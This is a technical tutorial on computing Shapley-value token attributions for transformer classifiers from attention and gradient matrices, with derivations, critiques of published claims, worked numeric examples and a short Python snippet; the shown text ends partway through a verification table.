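# Shapley value attribution for transformer tokens from pairwise attention

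## Background: attention weights, coalition games and the Shapley value

A transformer text classifier takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each class, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The probabilities do not show which words produced them. A local explanation gives each input token a score, also called an attribution, for its influence on one particular prediction. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes the aim more generally as finding the input features that most influenced the decision f(x) at one point x.

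Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group. The standard way of applying it to text requires many runs of the model on copies of the input with different tokens masked. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, proposed an alternative that requires less computation. They defined a game on the attention weights, which the model produces anyway in a single run, and computed the Shapley values of that game.

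### The attention matrix and the classification token

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. The network represents each token by a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and mix information between tokens. From the vector of token i, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $u_i$, using matrices learned in training. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

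$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector; without the division, vectors with many entries would produce very large dot products. The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all tokens, so the weights in row i are positive and sum to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}u_j$. An entry $A_{ij}$ of the attention matrix is therefore the weight of token j in the next representation of token i. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) gives the same interpretation.

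Take the two-word review "great film". BERT, a widely used text model, adds a classification token (CLS) at the front of the input and a separator token at the end. With the separator left out to keep the table small, one head's attention matrix might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| From \ to | CLS | great | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| great | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
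| film | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Scaled dot products of 0, 0.92 and 0.41 would produce the top row. Their exponentials are about 1, 2.5 and 1.5, and dividing each by their sum of 5 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Attention has a direction. The token "great" attends to "film" with weight 0.6, while "film" attends to "great" with weight 0.7.

The classification token does not represent a word. Its vector in the final layer serves as a summary of the whole input, and a small classification head turns that vector into class probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, since the other sub-layers process each token separately. Whatever "great" contributes to the prediction must therefore reach the classification token through attention, either directly or through other tokens, which makes attention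 a natural basis for explanations.

A large attention weight can matter very little. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so every input yields 144 attention matrices. Clark and colleagues collected these for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, compared with about 1/64 under an even spread. They also measured how strongly BERT's training loss responded to small changes in the weights. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator had almost no effect on the loss, and they suggested that heads attend to it to do nothing when their function does not apply. In the last layer, the classification token's attention had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. Such findings are one reason to multiply attention by its gradients before using it to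 score tokens.

### Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

A cooperative game has a set of N players and a characteristic function v. A coalition S is any subset of the players, and v assigns it a number v(S), with v of the empty set equal to 0. In text attribution, the players are the input tokens. In a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, the players are the patches. Two situations with the same v(S) for every S are the same game, whatever v measures.

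Suppose player 1 earns 2 alone, player 2 earns 1 alone, and the pair earns 5 together. The pair earns 2 more than the sum of what the players earn alone, and the total can be divided in several ways. A player's Shapley value is the increase it brings when the players join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | Increase from player 1 | Increase from player 2 |
|---|---|---|
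| 1, then 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 2, then 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

Player 1 receives 3 and player 2 receives 2. Each keeps what it earns alone and takes half of the joint surplus.

With more players, many orders place the same set of players ahead of player i, so it is more economical to sum over coalitions. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

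where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of all players and |S| is the number of players in S. The bracket holds the marginal contribution of player i to S. The fraction in front is the share of all N! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so these fractions add up to 1. In the two-player game both fractions are 1/2, and the formula gives (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for player 1, as in the table.

Lloyd Shapley arrived at the formula in 1953 from properties that a fair division should have. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four:

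- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to v($\mathcal{N}$), so the division leaves nothing over.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, a player's value in it is the sum of its values in those two. Doubling every v(S) likewise doubles every value.

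Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all of these axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that other rules become possible if any one axiom is dropped. Efficiency and symmetry are easy to defend as fairness, but linearity is harder to defend, and Serrano calls it the axiom with the least normative content, mainly a mathematical convenience. Linearity is useful when a model has 144 attention heads because, if each head defines its own game, the Shapley values of the average game are the averages of the heads' Shapley values.

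The axioms also do not guarantee that the scores are informative. For example, suppose a model f multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero, and v(S) is the expected output when the features in S are known. Then v(S) is zero unless S contains every feature, so by symmetry each feature receives f(x)/d, however large or small its own value is. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* treats such results as evidence that the Shapley value suits additive models better than models whose features interact.

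### The cost of an exact answer

A set of N players has 2^N subsets. The Shapley formula gives every non-empty coalition a non-zero weight, so changing any single v(S) changes the result, and an exact calculation for an arbitrary game must include them all. If v(S) comes from running the model on a masked input, then at 1,000 runs per second the calculation takes about 33 seconds for 15 tokens (32,768 coalitions) and about twelve days for 30 tokens. Eggen and colleagues therefore used masking to compute exact values only for film-review sentences of 15 tokens or fewer.

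One way around this is to sample some of the coalitions and accept an estimate, as KernelSHAP does. The other is to choose a characteristic function whose known structure reduces the sum to a short formula. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) called the search for games with fast exact solutions an important direction for future work, but warned that such games may involve trade-offs.

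### Any list of scores is a Shapley value of some game

The simplest structure of all is the additive game, in which every player i has a fixed score $c_i$ and a coalition is worth the sum of its members' scores. Then, for every coalition S without i,

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = \sum_{j\in S\cup\{i\}} c_j - \sum_{j\in S} c_j = c_i$$

and since the weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1, the average of this constant is $\phi_i(v) = c_i$.

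When a coalition's value is the sum of its members' attention scores, the Shapley formula returns those same scores. For example, take the top row of the attention matrix for "great film", and let a coalition of words be worth the total attention that the classification token gives to its members. Then "great" alone is worth 0.5, "film" alone 0.3 and the pair 0.8, and the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.3. Eggen and colleagues propose a game of this form, using gradient-weighted entries, and remark that its Shapley values are a scaled version of those entries. The scaling factor is exactly 1. Shapley's original 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, located the difficulty of evaluating a game in "essential" games, in which, unlike this one, cooperation creates something extra to divide.

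The same two-line argument works for any scores, including random ones. If we assign each token a number and define v(S) as the sum of the numbers for the tokens in S, then those numbers are the Shapley values of v and satisfy all four axioms.

This appears to contradict a published theorem, but the theorem is false as worded. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that if some player receives more attention than another, there is no game whose Shapley values are the attention weights, and Eggen and colleagues repeat the claim. The small matrix is a counterexample. Its column sums are 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 for CLS, 1.5 for "great" and 1.1 for "film", and the additive game with those three scores has them as its Shapley values.

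The proof has a gap because efficiency determines v only for the full set of three players, which must be worth the total attention, 3. For smaller coalitions, the proof assumes that when a token leaves, the remaining tokens redistribute their attention among themselves so that each remaining row still sums to 1. Any coalition is then worth the number of its members, so each player adds 1 and every Shapley value is 1, which cannot equal 1.5. This rules out the redistribution game, where "great" and "film" together are worth 2, but it does not rule out the additive game, where they are worth 2.6.

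Different games can also have the same Shapley values. The players worth 2 and 1 alone and 5 together received 3 and 2. Two players worth 3 and 2 alone and 5 together receive the same values, although their cooperation adds nothing. Since the game cannot be identified from the scores alone, calling a score a Shapley value is not very informative unless the characteristic function is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls that function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution.

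### The model game and the attention game

The most direct choice is the model game, in which v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S remain visible. Eggen and colleagues replace every word outside S with a mask token, keep the special tokens in place, and use the model's prediction for the explained class as v(S). Other researchers replace the missing features with values from reference data, or average the output over inputs that agree with the visible features, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls conditional expectations. Each method gives a different v and, in general, different scores for the same prediction.

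The empty coalition also has to be given a value. Suppose the classifier gives "great film" a positive probability of 0.95, with 0.90 when only "great" is visible, 0.60 when only "film" is, and 0.50 when both words are masked. The definition requires v of the empty set to be 0, and Eggen and colleagues set it to 0 without changing the other values. The Shapley values are then 0.625 for "great" and 0.325 for "film", which add up to 0.95. Subtracting 0.50 from every coalition's value instead gives 0.375 and 0.075, which add up to the 0.45 that the words contributed beyond the masked input. Without the subtraction, each token's score includes an equal share of the baseline, 0.25 here. This doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it makes "film" look far more important than it is, and it can change a ranking by absolute value when some scores are negative.

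An attention game computes v(S) from the attention weights of the full, unmasked input. One run of the model supplies the weights, and one backward pass supplies the gradients if the method uses them. The value of any coalition is then a sum of table entries. Eggen and colleagues call this a proxy game. Its Shapley values divide up attention rather than probability, and even when computed exactly, they approximate the model's behaviour only as well as the proxy does. The model game uses the quantity a user wants explained, up to the choice of mask and baseline, but its exact Shapley values take too much computation for all except short inputs, so for longer ones the user must estimate them.

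## Building the matrix of token interactions

An attention game computes every coalition value from one table of token pairs. If the wrong pair gets credit in that table, even exact Shapley values will reproduce the mistake. Eggen and colleagues build their table from attention weights and gradients. *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) had already used this combination to explain BERT's predictions.

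### Two passes through the model

The matrix M takes one forward pass and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the full, unmasked input and store the attention matrix $A^{\ell h}$ of every layer ℓ and head h.
2. Choose the class k to explain and take its logit, the raw score that the model computes before a final softmax turns scores into probabilities. Backpropagate from the logit to get a gradient matrix $G_k^{\ell h}$ for every head. Entry ij is the rate at which the logit changes with $A_{ij}$.
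3. Replace negative gradients with zero (the ReLU function) and multiply the two matrices entry by entry.
4. Average the products over all L layers and H heads.

In one line, with a circle for entrywise multiplication:

$$M_k = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell h}\circ \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(G_k^{\ell h}\bigr)$$

Step 1 can fail because fast attention code computes a head's output without storing the full attention matrix. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* documentation lists several such implementations for its Transformers library, along with a plain one named "eager", which is the one to load here. In PyTorch, the user must also request the gradients of the attention matrices before the backward pass, because gradients of intermediate results are discarded by default. Memory is rarely a problem. For a 512-token input, the 144 attention matrices of BERT-base take about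 151 megabytes in single precision, and their gradients take the same amount.

Take "great film" once more, in an invented model with two layers of one head each. The attention matrix from the background section serves as layer 1, and the gradients are made up:

| From \ to | CLS | great | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| great | 0.1 × (−0.5), set to 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
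| film | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.2 × (−1.0), set to 0 |

In layer 2, suppose the classification token attends to CLS, "great" and "film" with weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the gradients are 0, 0.8 and −0.5. The products are 0, 0.40 and, after ReLU, 0. The other two rows of layer 2 are zero in any model of this type, since only the classification token's final vector reaches the classification head. Averaging the two layers gives M:

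| From \ to | CLS | great | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| great | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| film | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0 |

Eggen and colleagues also test a plain average of the attention matrices, which needs no backward pass. In this example, its top row is 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. "Film" scores 70% as high as "great" in that row, compared with 12% in M. The plain average is also the same for every class, so the evidence for "positive" and for "negative" would be identical.

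### What the Taylor expansion justifies

The product of attention and gradient comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. Let g(A) be the class logit as a function of one head's attention matrix, with the rest of the network computing as usual. If another matrix B replaces A, the expansion predicts

$$g(B) \approx g(A) + \sum_{i,j}(B_{ij}-A_{ij})\,G_{ij}$$

Setting every entry of B to zero switches the head off, and rearranging gives

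$$g(A)-g(0) \approx \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,G_{ij}$$

So each product is one pair's share of the estimated difference the head makes. Eggen and colleagues write the right-hand side as an approximation of g(A) itself, which would be correct only if g(0) were zero. It generally isn't, because a transformer adds each layer's input to its output (a residual connection) and the other heads stay active. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) raises the same objection to attributions that use zero attention as a neutral baseline, because the reference output can vary from case to case and offset the scores when those pathways are still active.

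The gradient also brings in information that the attention weight lacks. If $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output for token i (the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors $u_j$), the chain rule gives $G_{ij}=\delta_i\cdot u_j$, and therefore

$$A_{ij}G_{ij}=\delta_i\cdot(A_{ij}u_j)$$

The entry measures how far the vector that i receives from j extends in the direction that raises the logit. A large attention weight therefore produces only a small entry if the value vector is tiny or irrelevant to the logit. *Contribution Weights* (2026) indirectly supports including the value vectors. Its measure, which combines attention with the relative size and direction of each token's contribution, predicted the damage from removing tokens better than raw attention did at every removal rate tested.

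The expansion is local, however, and switching off a head is a large change. Suppose the logit depends on a single attention weight a as 2a − a², and a is 0.8. Removing the attention lowers the logit by 0.96. The gradient at 0.8 is only 0.4, and multiplying it by the weight gives 0.32, a third of the true effect. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, reduce this error by averaging the gradient over 20 steps between zero attention and the actual matrix. Here their formula gives 0.928. They process one layer at a time, which takes up to 240 forward and backward passes for the 12 layers of BERT-base, and they report about one second for a 128-token input on a V100 graphics processor. That is still quick, but a single gradient takes much less computation.

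Another difficulty is that attention weights can't vary independently, because each row must sum to 1. In layer 1 of the example, "film" has a positive gradient of 0.4 in the top row, so its attention counts as support in M. But moving 0.1 of the classification token's attention from "great" to "film" would change the logit by 0.1 × (0.4 − 1.2) = −0.08. A positive entry means that the attention helps compared with no attention, but more attention to that token could still lower the logit because it must be taken from other tokens.

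ReLU then sets negative entries to zero, so the entries of M no longer add up to even a first-order estimate of the heads' effect on the logit, and a word that counts as evidence against the class can't score below zero. For instance, entries of 0.3 and −0.2 total 0.1 before ReLU and 0.3 after it. In the example, the classification token's attention to "film" has products of 0.12 in layer 1 and −0.20 in layer 2. Their average is −0.04, which is mild evidence against the class, but M has 0.06 because ReLU changes the −0.20 to 0 before averaging.

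Averaging over layers loses the routes by which information travels. For example, suppose "great" affects the logit only through "film". In layer 1, the "film" position attends to "great" with weight 0.5, and in layer 2, the classification token (CLS) attends to the "film" position with weight 0.4. If the signal starts at 10 and nothing else contributes, the logit is 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2. Attention times gradient is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the first step and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the second, so after averaging, M has 1 for film-to-great, 1 for CLS-to-film and 0 for CLS-to-great. The CLS row assigns all the credit to "film", even though all of the information came from "great". The layer 1 gradient does include the effect of later layers, but averaging loses the order of the steps, so M doesn't show that a late-layer "film" vector may mostly contain information from other words.

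*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) keeps the layers separate for a similar reason and averages only over heads. It offers three versions of the table, built from attention, from positive gradients, or from the positive part of the product of attention and gradient. Before averaging, the third has the same entries as the Grad-SAM product, because attention weights are never negative, so ReLU can be applied before or after the multiplication. The order of ReLU and averaging does matter. For two heads with products of −0.3 and 0.2, the result is 0.1 if ReLU comes first and 0 if averaging comes first.

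### The Grad-SAM ablation

Because ReLU distorts the sum so much, its use needs empirical support. Barkan and colleagues provided this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which matter. They fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews (SST and IMDB), news topics (AG News) and reading comprehension (MultiRC), and scored each token by adding up its entries across all layers and heads. In one test, they kept the top 20% of tokens (30% for IMDB), masked the rest and measured macro F1, a classification score that weights all classes equally. In the other, they masked the top 20% and measured the drop in accuracy, which they called AOPC. Higher is better on both, and each cell below gives F1 and then AOPC.

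| Entries used | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .801 / .113 | .855 / .118 | .837 / .047 | .632 / .093 |
| Gradient | .706 / .072 | .792 / .109 | .715 / .031 | .634 / .113 |
| Positive gradient | .819 / .179 | .911 / .132 | .946 / .059 | .657 / .120 |
| Attention × gradient | .810 / .152 | .778 / .120 | .743 / .052 | .636 / .103 |
| Grad-SAM (attention × positive gradient) | .823 / .195 | .921 / .140 | .949 / .065 | .662 / .122 |

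For comparison, the full texts gave F1 scores of .904, .942, .957 and .682.

ReLU contributes the most to Grad-SAM's performance. Adding it to the product of attention and gradient raises F1 by only .013 on SST but by .143 on AG News and .206 on IMDB. Barkan and colleagues explain that BERT has many near-zero attention weights with negative gradients, and their sum can outweigh the few entries that carry useful evidence. Multiplying by attention adds much less, since positive gradients alone come within .010 of Grad-SAM's F1 on every dataset. The table includes no uncertainty estimates, so a gap such as .823 against .819 on SST is weak evidence that attention weights improve on positive gradients alone.

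Barkan and colleagues also conclude that Grad-SAM outperforms the other methods, but in their own AG News results it scores worse on AOPC (.140) than a baseline that ranks words by the classification token's attention (.177). Eggen and colleagues found a similar advantage for the classification token's row when they compared attention games with SHAP.

Later experiments mostly support ReLU, with an exception that matters for texts with mixed evidence. *DEX-AR* (2026) tested it on models that answer questions about images, scoring how well the highlighted region overlapped the right one. ReLU raised the overlap from 24.54 to 33.05 points on LLaVA, but by only 0.65 on PaliGemma and 2 on Florence-2. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) compared positive, signed and absolute gradients in a vision transformer. Absolute gradients could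 not distinguish classes. Signed gradients worked poorly on pictures of a single object but did better than positive ones on pictures with objects of two classes, because the object of the other class received negative scores.

They then stitched a zebra beside each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Signed and positive gradients differed little when they masked patches from the highest score down, but signed gradients did clearly better when they masked from the lowest score up. This test favours signed scores because every picture contains a competing object by design. However, a review that praises the acting and condemns the plot also contains competing evidence. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, keep both signs to handle such cases. They take the main scores from integrated gradients on each layer's token vectors and use attention gradients only to adjust them for context.

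### Rows, columns and split words

A token's influence on the others is the sum of its column in M, which contains the attention it receives. Code that sums the rows instead will run without an error but can reverse the ranking. In the example, the column sums are 0.74 for "great" and 0.21 for "film", while the row sums are 0.18 and 0.225.

Papers differ in how they index the attention matrix. Hao and colleagues define $A_{ij}$ as the attention that token i puts on token j, as does the softmax formula in the background section. Barkan and colleagues describe $A_{ij}$ as the attention that token i receives from token j, and sum over j. But under their formula for A, with the usual softmax over each row, that sum would add up the attention that token i puts on all tokens. For raw attention, the sum would be 1 per head for every token, so all tokens would tie in the attention-only ranking. The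 attention-only variant scored .801 on SST, which suggests that their code summed attention received, as their text describes, and that only the notation is transposed.

If a row of the raw attention matrix sums to 1 before the matrix is multiplied by anything, rows represent the tokens giving attention and columns represent the tokens receiving it. This orientation matters for a game that uses only the classification token's row, because transposing $M$ would replace the attention that token gives with the attention it receives. Orientation does not affect a game that adds $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ for each pair.

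Words that the tokenizer splits raise a related problem. Clark and colleagues found that about 8% of the words in their data were split. They built a word-level attention matrix by summing the attention to a word's pieces and averaging the attention from them, which keeps every row sum at 1. The rows of M don't sum to 1 anyway, and its entries are contributions, so that reason for averaging doesn't apply. Averaging would keep only a third of the total in the rows of a three-piece word, while summing in both directions preserves the total of M. The pieces should also be merged only after the attention weights are multiplied by the gradients. If two pieces receive attention of 0.3 and 0.1 with gradients of 1 and −1, the rectified products sum to 0.3, but adding the attention weights and the gradients first gives 0.4 × 0 = 0.

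### Special tokens and attention sinks

BERT's separator token, which Clark and colleagues found draws heavy attention, is an attention sink, meaning a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies and found sinks in text, image and multimodal models. A common explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the head learns to put the surplus where it does no harm. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in the translation model NLLB-200, about 83% of the decoder's attention to the source text goes to the end-of-sentence token and about 12% to the content words. Sinks persist after fine-tuning. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) traced the vertical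 stripes in the attention maps of fine-tuned models almost entirely to the classification and separator tokens.

One way to find sinks is to look for columns whose sum far exceeds the average. Su and colleagues mention a threshold of 1,000 times the mean, which cannot work for BERT. Each row sums to 1, so the mean column sum is 1 and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens, which is at most 512. If two separators share half of all attention equally in a 128-token input, each has a column sum of 32, so a threshold of 10 times the mean would catch them.

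Multiplying by gradients reduces the problem, because sinks tend to have small value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five generative language models, the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary one in the same head. Since $G_{ij}=\delta_i\cdot u_j$, an attention weight of 0.6 on a vector one fifth of the usual length contributes as much as a weight of 0.12 on a vector of the usual length, if both vectors align equally well with $\delta_i$. They may not, because the paper also found that sink vectors point in unusual directions. The evidence is more direct for BERT. Hao and colleagues show an example in which the separator receives high attention but little attribution, which is consistent with the small gradients that Clark and colleagues found.

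Both methods also exclude special tokens from the ranking. Eggen and colleagues allow only the original tokens as players, and Barkan and colleagues set the scores of special tokens to minus infinity. This keeps the separator from ranking first, but *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions from attention between words alone if the model uses its attention to special tokens. In the "great film" example, the entries of M total 0.975. The classification token's attention to the two words accounts for 0.56 of that and the word-to-word entries for only 0.39, so a game restricted to words leaves out more than half of the total.

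Rescaling each row of raw attention to sum to 1 after dropping the special tokens can change which token ranks highest. Suppose one head gives 0.9 to the separator, 0.08 to "great" and 0.02 to "film", and another gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Averaging the raw weights puts "film" ahead, 0.31 to 0.19, but rescaling each head first puts "great" ahead, 0.57 to 0.43. If attention to the separator means that a head is idle, rescaling gives that head the same weight in the average as an active one, so it is better to keep the raw weights.

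This treatment does not apply to punctuation. Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's deep layers often attend to full stops and commas, which are ordinary tokens and therefore players. In one news item that Eggen and colleagues present, a full stop ranks in the top fifth of tokens even with gradient weighting.

### Logit or probability

Both teams differentiate the logit rather than the probability. With a single output logit, the choice only rescales M. The gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times that of the logit, a factor of 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Rankings within a text stay the same, but using the probability gives confident predictions tiny scores, so the logit is better for comparing texts.

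A single logit rises with the positive class, so explaining a negative prediction requires reversing the sign of the gradients before ReLU. Otherwise, M keeps only the entries that count against the prediction.

With two or more logits, the choice of which quantity to differentiate can change which entries of M remain after ReLU. Suppose more attention to some word raises the "positive" logit at a rate of 0.3 and the "negative" logit at a rate of 0.5. Differentiating the positive logit alone keeps the entry as support for "positive". But the probability of "positive" depends on the positive logit minus the negative one, so more of that attention would lower it. Differentiating this difference gives −0.2, and ReLU removes the entry. Cui and colleagues use differences of this kind to find the features that separate two similar classes, such as a snail and a conch. The difference is the more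 suitable target for explaining the predicted probability of a two-class text model.

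## Defining the game and computing its values exactly

The matrix M has one entry for every ordered pair of tokens, but an explanation needs one score per token. Eggen and colleagues define three attention games that turn M into such scores. They give exact shortcuts for two and estimate the third by sampling. However, one short formula covers both games that use pairs of tokens, so none of the three needs sampling, for texts or for images.

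### Three ways to value a coalition

The CLS game uses only the classification token's row of M. A coalition S is worth the total of that row's entries for its members:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$$

This game is additive, so the Shapley value of token i is $M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$, and a user can read the scores directly from the CLS row of $M$.

The mutual game leaves out the classification token and adds up the entries between the members of a coalition, in both directions. Let $w_{ij}=M_{ij}+M_{ji}$ be the weight of the pair i and j, and let $d_i=M_{ii}$ be the diagonal entry of token i, which comes from its attention to itself. Then

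$$v(S)=\begin{cases}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}w_{ij} & \text{if } S \text{ has two or more members}\\ d_i & \text{if } S=\{i\}\\ 0 & \text{if } S \text{ is empty}\end{cases}$$

The middle line covers coalitions of one token. Such a coalition has no pairs, so its value is the token's diagonal entry, which drops out as soon as another token joins. Eggen and colleagues considered counting the diagonal in every coalition but decided against it because these entries mostly reflect a token's importance to itself, and they wanted the game to capture relations between tokens.

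The maximum game has the same lone-token rule but uses the larger of the two directions as the pair weight, so $w_{ij}=\max(M_{ij},M_{ji})$. The two games differ only by the smaller entry of each pair. If M were symmetric, every pair weight in the maximum game would be half that in the mutual game.

Implementations of these games should count each pair once. The published definition sums over all i and j in S with i ≠ j, which could be read as counting every pair twice, as (i, j) and as (j, i). The derivation in the paper's appendix shows that each pair counts once, because it sets the worth of two tokens at $M_{ij}+M_{ji}$. Counting twice would double the pair weights but not the diagonal entries, so it could change a close ranking.

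The choice of game can greatly change the Shapley values. In the invented "great film" example, the CLS game gives "great" 0.50 and "film" 0.06. For the mutual game, the relevant entries of M are 0.15 from "great" to "film", 0.21 from "film" to "great", and 0.03 and 0 on the diagonal. The pair is worth 0.36. If "great" joins first, it adds 0.03 and "film" adds the other 0.33. If "film" joins first, it adds nothing and "great" adds 0.36. The Shapley values are therefore 0.195 for "great" and 0.165 for "film".

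The mutual game gives the two words nearly equal values because it splits every pair weight in half. More than half of the 0.36 comes from the "film" position attending to "great", which moves information from "great" to "film", but "film" still gets half of the credit. The game measures how much a token takes part in useful exchanges, regardless of their direction.

### Deriving the formula

Each pair-based game is the sum of a game with only the pair weights and a game with only the lone-token rule, where {i} has value $d_i$ and every other coalition has value zero. Because the Shapley value is linear, a token's Shapley value in the full game is the sum of its Shapley values in these two games.

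Each token's share of the pair weights is its average contribution over all orders in which the tokens can join one at a time. Token i adds $w_{ij}$ when it joins if j is already present, and adds nothing for that pair otherwise. Token j comes before i in exactly half of all orders, so i's share is $\tfrac12 w_{ij}$ for each other token j.

The lone-token rule affects token i's contribution only when i joins first or second. Token i joins first in 1/N of the orders, where N is the number of word tokens, and adds $d_i$. It joins second in another 1/N, and its arrival removes $d_j$ from the coalition's worth, where j is the token that was alone. Every other token is equally likely to be j, so the average loss is the mean of the other diagonal entries.

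Adding the two parts gives

$$\phi_i=\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}w_{ij}+\frac1N\left(d_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d_j\right)$$

The second term also equals $(d_i-\bar d)/(N-1)$, where $\bar d$ is the mean of all $N$ diagonal entries. These terms sum to zero over the tokens, so the scores sum to the total of all pair weights. That total is the worth of the full set of tokens, so the scores satisfy efficiency. If a text has only one word token, there are no partners to average over, and the token's score is $d_1$.

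Eggen and colleagues reach an equivalent but longer result for the mutual game. They split the Shapley sum into the empty coalition, the coalitions with one member and all larger ones, and obtain

$$\phi_i=\frac{d_i}{N}+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j\ne i}(w_{ij}-d_j)+\left(\frac12-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\right)\sum_{j\ne i}w_{ij}$$

The pair weights appear once with the factor 1/(N(N−1)) and once with its negative, so these terms cancel and leave the shorter formula. In that formula, the diagonal affects a token's score only to the extent that the token's own entry differs from the average.

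*Marginal Contribution Nets*, by Ieong and Shoham, provides an independent check on the correction term above. It describes a game as a list of rules, each of which adds a value to a coalition if certain players are present and certain others absent. The paper derives the Shapley value of each rule and adds the results. The lone-token rule for i is "i present, all others absent", with value $d_i$. The formulas for this rule give $d_i/N$ to token i and $-d_i/(N(N-1))$ to each of the others, and summing over all N lone-token rules reproduces the correction term.

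In Python, if M is a NumPy array that contains only the rows and columns of the word tokens, the whole calculation takes four lines:

```python
W = M + M.T                # for the maximum game: np.maximum(M, M.T)
np.fill_diagonal(W, 0)
d = np.diag(M)
phi = W.sum(axis=1) / 2 + (d - d.mean()) / (len(d) - 1)
```

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a text has three word tokens and the following M, again with invented numbers:

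| From \ to | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | .10 | .05 | .30 |
| Token 2 | .02 | .04 | .20 |
| Token 3 | .40 | .10 | .16 |

The seven non-empty coalitions have these values:

| Coalition | Mutual game | Maximum game |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | .10 | .10 |
| {2} | .04 | .04 |
| {3} | .16 | .16 |
| {1, 2} | .05 + .02 = .07 | .05 |
| {1, 3} | .30 + .40 = .70 | .40 |
| {2, 3} | .20 + .10 = .30 | .20 |
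| {1, 2, 3} | 1.07 | .65 |

In both games, tokens 1 and 2 together are worth less than token 1 alone, although M has no negative entries. This happens because the lone-token rule drops the .10 on the diagonal when token 2 is added.

The mean of the diagonal is .10, so the corrections are 0 for token 1, (.04 − .10)/2 = −.03 for token 2 and (.16 − .10)/2 = .03 for token 3. The formula gives:

| Token | Mutual game | Maximum game |
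|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½(.07 + .70) + 0 = .385 | ½(.05 + .40) + 0 = .225 |
| 2 | ½(.07 + .30) − .03 = .155 | ½(.05 + .20) − .03 = .095 |
| 3 | ½(.70 + .30) + .03 = .530 | ½(.40 + .20) + .03 = .330 |
| Total | 1.07 | .65 |

The maximum game is the one for which Eggen and colleagues offer no formula, so its first score deserves a check against the definition of the Shapley value. Token 1 makes the following contributions over the six possible orders:

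| Order of joining | Increase from token 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | .10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | .10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | .05 − .04 = .01 |
| 3, 1, 2 | .40 − .16 = .24 |
| 2, 3, 1 | .65 − .20 = .45 |
| 3, 2, 1 | .65 − .20 = .45 |

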